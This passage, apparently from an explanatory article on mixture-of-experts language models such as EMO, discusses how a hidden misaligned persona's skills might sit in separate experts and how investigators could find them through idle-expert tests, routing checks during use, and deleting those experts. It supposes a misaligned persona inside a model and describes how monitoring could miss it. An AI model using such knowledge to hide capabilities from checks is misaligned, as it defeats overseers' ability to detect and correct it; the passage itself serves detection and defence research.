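Separate experts would at least give investigators specific parts of the model to examine. An ordinary reply uses nearly every expert in a layer, as the earlier arithmetic suggested, so a group that stayed idle through a large and varied set of tests would stand out. Testers could then force those experts to run and see what the model did. Wang and colleagues, who built EMO, propose a similar check during use. They suggest investigating when a model answers a mathematics question while relying heavily on experts associated with creative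 writing or low-quality web pages. Neither check would help if the misaligned persona's skill depended on particular neurons inside experts that every persona uses.

Once investigators had found the group of experts behind the skill, they could delete it, and the misaligned persona would lose the skill with almost no effect on the assistant. They couldn't remove a shared skill this way without also affecting the assistant. A misaligned persona that shares all the assistant's abilities is more dangerous as soon as someone elicits it, but thorough tests of the assistant give a fair idea of what the persona can do.
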